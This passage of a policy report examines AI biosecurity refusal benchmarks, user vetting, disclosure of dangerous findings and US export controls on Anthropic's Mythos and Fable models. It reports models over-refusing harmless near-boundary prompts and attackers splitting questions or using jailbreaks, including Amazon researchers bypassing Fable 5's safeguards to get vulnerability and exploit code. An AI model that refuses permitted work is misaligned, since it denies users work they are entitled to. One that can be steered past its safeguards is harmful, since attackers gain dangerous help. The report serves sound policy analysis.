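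Wybitul also wants to stop people from assembling a hazard out of harmless answers. An attacker whose direct question is refused can split it into smaller ones that each look like ordinary coursework. Under the proposal, the system would refuse the doubtful questions by default, so the attacker would need real credentials, not just clever wording. But Wybitul acknowledges that some dangerous projects may require only knowledge that ordinary scientists cannot do without. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that attackers can also spread the questions across several accounts and pass identity checks with stolen documents.

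The company would make all these decisions. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers in countries that do not issue the required certificates, but does not describe a way to appeal. The system would also link people's names to their questions, which would create a risk of surveillance and leaks.

### What models refuse today

Any such system needs a list of what to restrict. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, offer one for biology in the form of a test. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to win consensus approval in three rounds of review. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorted the prompts into three sets:

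- 249 prompts concern the narrow topics most likely to contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse them for everyone, except specially vetted researchers who are testing the safeguards, and developers should remove the material from training data.
- 149 prompts concern dual-use research. Models should answer them only for verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work.
- 144 prompts are harmless, though many come close to a dangerous subject. Models should always answer them.

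The team gave the prompts to 52 models from ten developers without presenting any credentials, so a model should have refused all 398 prompts in the first two sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 5.6 percent. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless set, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 percent. Its mistaken refusals clustered in topics near the boundary, so a biosecurity student would encounter them far more often than someone studying plant cells.

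More caution does not always make a model much less useful. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted prompts rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while its score on the harmless ones barely changed. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent over the same period. Because results can change this much within weeks, the scores describe the models only on the days they were tested. The scores measure whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or would have helped anyone in a laboratory. The team did not test multi-turn conversations or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, so even a high score may overstate how well a model resists a determined user.

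The bigger problem for controlled access is that users can go to another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. DeepSeek-V3.1 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's checks. The most cautious open-weight model in the test, GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1 percent. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones. It concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. Vetting still limits access to capabilities that only the leading closed models have, but these figures suggest that open-weight models soon catch up.

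### Vetting the users

Marshall and colleagues recommend verified access but say that developers have not systematically deployed it for biosecurity. They name several obstacles: people share credentials, institutions differ in how well they supervise research, and an identity check reveals little about intent.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, sets out in more detail how vetting could work for specialised tools such as models that design proteins. It sorts tools into four risk levels based on how much they could help someone cause harm. Anyone may download a tool at the lowest level. At the second, users must show that they are identifiable and legitimate, for example with an institutional email address. At the third, they also need a reason to use the tool, and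 the provider might hold a video call, inspect government identification or look up their publications. At the highest level, they need a specific project, which the provider could confirm through grant documents or a colleague.

These requirements apply to people who want the complete model. The framework requires less of people who use the tool through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. The provider can then monitor for suspicious use and keep the safeguards on. Anyone could use a second-level tool through an API, and a user of a top-level tool would need a reason but not a specific project.

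Carter and Butchello modelled the checks for software users on those that DNA manufacturers use for their customers. When an order resembles part of a pathogen, manufacturers often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello consider lighter checks reasonable for software, which supplies no physical material.

Checks like these favour people at established, wealthy institutions. A scientist at a new laboratory in a poorer country may have no familiar employer, few publications and no large grant, yet have as good a reason to study an outbreak as anyone. Some of the experts consulted for the framework asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than software to judge the evidence. APIs could also widen access, because users would not need powerful computers of their own. The developer or the platform hosting the tool makes the final decision, and the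 framework asks platforms to apply clear criteria consistently. That would help rejected applicants argue their case, but it does not guarantee them an independent review.

Vetting comes too late for many existing tools, because once a developer has released a complete model, others can copy it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5 percent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The analysis found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how easy it was to obtain.

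### Findings about dangerous capabilities

A report that a model can help with a dangerous task may show an attacker which model to use and what to ask. But outsiders cannot judge a developer's safety claims without some of the same details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes a compromise for biological safety tests. Developers would publish the research question, the models they tested and the main findings. They would share in-depth methods and fully specified threat scenarios only within trusted networks, and disclose a model's specific vulnerabilities privately.

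SecureBio similarly publishes the models' scores on its own test but gives the prompts only to AI developers and verified researchers who request them. The paper also omits the name of one high-risk topic on which most of the models answered every question, since naming it would show attackers where safeguards are weakest. Because the prompts are restricted, most readers cannot check whether the specialists put each one in the right set. SecureBio decides who gets access, and its paper describes no way to appeal.

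Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, have written a procedure for deciding when to withhold their own biosecurity findings, including work on AI. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) asks the lead researcher to fill in a short form with the project proposal and a longer one within eight weeks of starting, then to repeat both before publication. The longer form includes scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. A grid converts the averages into one of four recommendations: publish normally, publish without the hazardous details, share the results only with people who need to know, or do not conduct the research.

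In the paper's example, a likelihood of 3 and a harm score of 2 lead to publication without the methods or sensitive data. That is a low threshold for withholding a method, although managers may depart from the grid. The paper also warns that the scale puts a 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance in the same category, so two catastrophic risks can look equal when one is a hundred times more likely. The centre's leadership makes the decision and can convene a review board of internal and outside experts, but the board only advises, and the paper describes no appeal. The paper also questions how well need-to-know sharing would work. One of its experts said that information is very hard to control once the government has it, a concern that also arose over the H5N1 papers.

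A company may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information from the published results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given two general reasons for withholding safety information, that it might help malicious actors or that it might be commercially sensitive. The stated aim in the METR case fits the commercial reason better, though a company that fears a race between developers could also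 call it a safety measure.

METR could not publish the redacted evidence, but it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its own findings depended on them, and share its highest-level conclusions about risk. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can therefore see that METR disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, but they cannot fully examine why. Anthropic's redactions rest on its arrangement with METR, and unlike holders of CUI, readers who doubt the redactions have no way to challenge them.

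Cotra (2026) argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. Other researchers therefore need to see the auditor's evidence to find out whether the methods work, whereas readers in a mature field might accept the verdict without it.

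A developer could instead report dangerous findings to the government. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a process for sharing them among developers, American agencies and other companies, loosely modeled on how security researchers report software flaws to the people who can fix them. An agency with the necessary legal authority could then treat its copy of a report as CUI, but the CUI rules would not normally cover the developer's own copy.

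## Export controls applied to AI models and their outputs

Export law, unlike the rules for Controlled Unclassified Information, can cover the answers that a private company's model writes for a private customer. Whether an export needs a licence depends on its content and its recipient, regardless of who produced the information. An engineer who designs a missile part with no government contract still needs permission to email the drawing overseas. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used these rules for the first time to control access to an AI model, and two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide.

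### How an answer can be an export

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related "technical data". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and the "technology" needed to develop, produce or use them. According to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), proprietary instructions for producing ricin or the 1918 influenza strain fall under the EAR, while information about agents modified for military use falls under ITAR.

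Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that some model outputs already fall under both the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control "technical data", and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control "technology". The definitions of both terms depend on what the information lets someone do and make no exception for machine-generated text, so they would cover a missile guidance schematic produced by a chatbot.

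The law holds the exporter responsible, and the EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending. A user in China who asks a model a question is the recipient, so cannot also be the exporter. The article concludes that the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access, at least when the same company develops and runs a closed model. That company decides which safeguards to install and which users to screen. Civil liability is strict, so a company might be liable for an export even if the user obtained the output with a jailbreak. This reading is plausible, but neither agency had issued authoritative guidance when the article appeared.

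The EAR and ITAR both exempt published information, and models learn mostly from public text, but the article gives several reasons why the exemptions may not cover their outputs. A model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that no single source contains. ITAR recognises only certain routes to publication, such as bookshops and libraries, so information on a public website might be exempt under the EAR but not under ITAR. A reply to one user is also not itself a publication, because nobody else receives it, though this matters only when the information is new. The argument therefore depends on how often models produce controlled information that hasn't already been published.

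The Law Reform Institute, a legal research organisation, asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons on the ITAR list. It worked with a specialist who used to classify items for the State Department. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and used no jailbreaks, so a determined user could probably get more. The Institute intended the test as a proof of concept, and did not measure how often models produce such information or build anything to check whether the answers were correct. It also withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to obtaining the information, so outsiders cannot check its classifications.

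A company that accepts the argument would still struggle to comply, as the article's example of three recipients shows. Suppose a Canadian in Canada, a South African in the United States and a Russian in Russia ask the same question and get the same controlled answer. Sending the answer to the Canadian may require no licence. Sending it to the South African may be a deemed export, even though it never leaves the country, and the law may prohibit sending it to the Russian. A company that checked only location would treat the South African as a domestic user. If the Russian disguised their location, the company might take them for a Canadian. The company would also have to classify the answer before sending it, which normally takes an expert hours.

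The company could instead block every subject that the two sets of rules touch, but those subjects include much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing. The article recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, because no filter will catch every controlled answer.

### The restrictions on Claude Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company let only the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies test it, under Project Glasswing. On June 2 the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The order expressly did not create a mandatory licensing requirement.

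Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a week later, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds he cited:

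- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Commerce issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send confidentially to a single company and which takes effect without public comment. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

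The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the officials' alarm easier to understand.

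Officials may have had other reasons too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that they worried that some organisations with access to Mythos were too closely linked to China.

Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26, allowing more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. His second letter did not mention Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, so at least two leading developers now had official limits on who could use their newest models.

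Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for official testing. Commerce had published no standard for imposing the controls, so other developers could not tell which of these steps would satisfy the department next time.

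### What the June letter covered, and the rules now

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described three things export controls might cover. A control on a model's weights would stop Anthropic from sending copies abroad or letting foreign employees handle them, but it wouldn't affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights. A control on outputs would apply only to answers containing sensitive technical information. A control on access would cover any use of the running model, even to write a poem.

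The June 12 letter required a licence for any export or transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models", and the department and the company treated ordinary use as covered, so the letter controlled the models and access to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not mention individual outputs or name any controlled item that the models could help someone build. The think tank R Street noted that the order did not prevent an American from using a model and forwarding its answers to a foreigner. Other export rules might have forbidden this, but only for answers whose content was controlled.

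The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since issued a broad new rule on AI chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS attached the requirement to the physical chips, which avoids the question of whether using a computer from abroad is an export. The rule also formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this removes the classification for AI model weights from the export control list. None of the changes the law firm lists restricts access to a model or the content of its answers.

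As of December 2026, no export rule specifically covers model outputs. The general definitions of controlled information remain in place, as does the possible liability that Just Security described, and Commerce can still send a company an "is informed" letter. The June executive order's review process is voluntary. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the process exempted American companies' open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish its framework. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary, because a developer that stays out could face a sudden export order.

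### Whether remote use is an export

The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with a model as a release of the model's technology. The user doesn't see the weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. The vote suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, but it doesn't settle what the existing statute means.

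Commerce could object that access lets a rival copy much of what a model can do through distillation, in which a developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release under the deemed export rule. The EAR exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from that rule, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

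Rozenshtein suggests a different basis for control that avoids the dispute about remote use. A user clearly receives each answer, and an answer may contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item. This argument would justify blocking particular answers, but it is less convincing as a basis for the June order, which also stopped foreign users from asking harmless questions. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate harmless requests from those seeking such information, which the company disputed.

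The order had other legal weaknesses. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Four members of Congress asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

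### Published information and free speech

The Harvard Law Review essay also argues that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the EAR exemption for published software, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5. The exemption fits poorly because the public had access to a service while the software stayed on Anthropic's computers. It fits open-weight models better, and would limit Commerce's ability to control them.

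The First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, underlies these exemptions. Requiring a licence to share information raises a serious constitutional problem because people need official permission before they communicate. The closest precedent involves the company Defense Distributed, which posted files online for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2013 the State Department told it to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed export of technical data. The company sued, and in 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, in *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*, refused by two votes to one to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The majority held that the risk to national security outweighed the temporary harm to the company. It did not decide whether the restriction violated the First Amendment.

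The ruling helps the government mainly in the early stages of a lawsuit. A developer with a good constitutional argument may still lose months of access while the courts consider it, and those months can be most of an AI model's commercial life. The ruling does not establish that the government may require private people to get a license before publishing technical information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) later left that question open too, dismissing a challenge to the arms-export licensing rules because they did not cover the speech that the plaintiff, Stagg, had planned.

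AI also raises the question of whose speech a control would restrict. A person chooses to publish a gun file, whereas nobody at an AI developer writes or reads most of a model's answers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. That seems prudent, especially since the June order had no published criteria and no deadline for ending it.

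### Foreign and rival models

After the order, Anthropic tested whether other models could give users the same help. Several less capable models found the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report, and all eight models tested could produce the exploit demonstration. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot, which American controls on Anthropic do not cover. BIS can remove or modify a control when a comparable item is available abroad, but Just Security notes that it does so item by item, a procedure that suits machine tools better than models that can answer questions on thousands of subjects.

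Anthropic had a stake in this result, and the tests cover only what the Amazon researchers found. Fable 5 is built on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. A broader jailbreak might therefore unlock abilities that Kimi K2.7 does not have. Anthropic said nobody had found one, but it expected someone eventually would.

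Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards that officials could apply. They could control a model only if it adds materially to what adversaries can already do, or they could control any model with a sensitive ability, even if others offer the same ability. The second, stricter standard is defensible because a government can't recall a capability after it has spread. Applied consistently, though, it would cover nearly every leading model, and Commerce imposed no similar order on GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws.

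### Effects on biosecurity testing

Export controls can also hinder efforts to make models safer. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel point out that many of the specialists who test whether models can help people make biological weapons are foreign nationals. If a Canadian at an American laboratory sees a model's instructions for making ricin, the laboratory may have exported controlled information to Canada. A licence can take a month or more, while developers often finish their tests within weeks. The three lawyers fear that companies will exclude foreign experts or test less.

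Whether sharing controlled information with foreign experts requires a licence depends on the recipient and the subject. The EAR require no licence to share certain biological technology with nationals of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. Many of the foreign experts in question come from these countries. ITAR is stricter, and its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents. The agencies that administer the EAR and ITAR can both issue authorisations lasting several years, so a laboratory that plans ahead need not apply for every test.

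OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were a "roadblock" to safety testing, though Bloomfield and colleagues do not name a test that a company cancelled because of the rules. They also acknowledge that the rules can encourage testing, because a developer that may be liable for controlled answers has a reason to find out what its model can produce before releasing it. They want the agencies to keep that incentive while exempting approved testers, subject to staff screening, record-keeping and audits.

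The June order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, who lost access to both models while the company was working on the safeguard that officials wanted it to fix. The June 26 letter exempted them only for Mythos 5.
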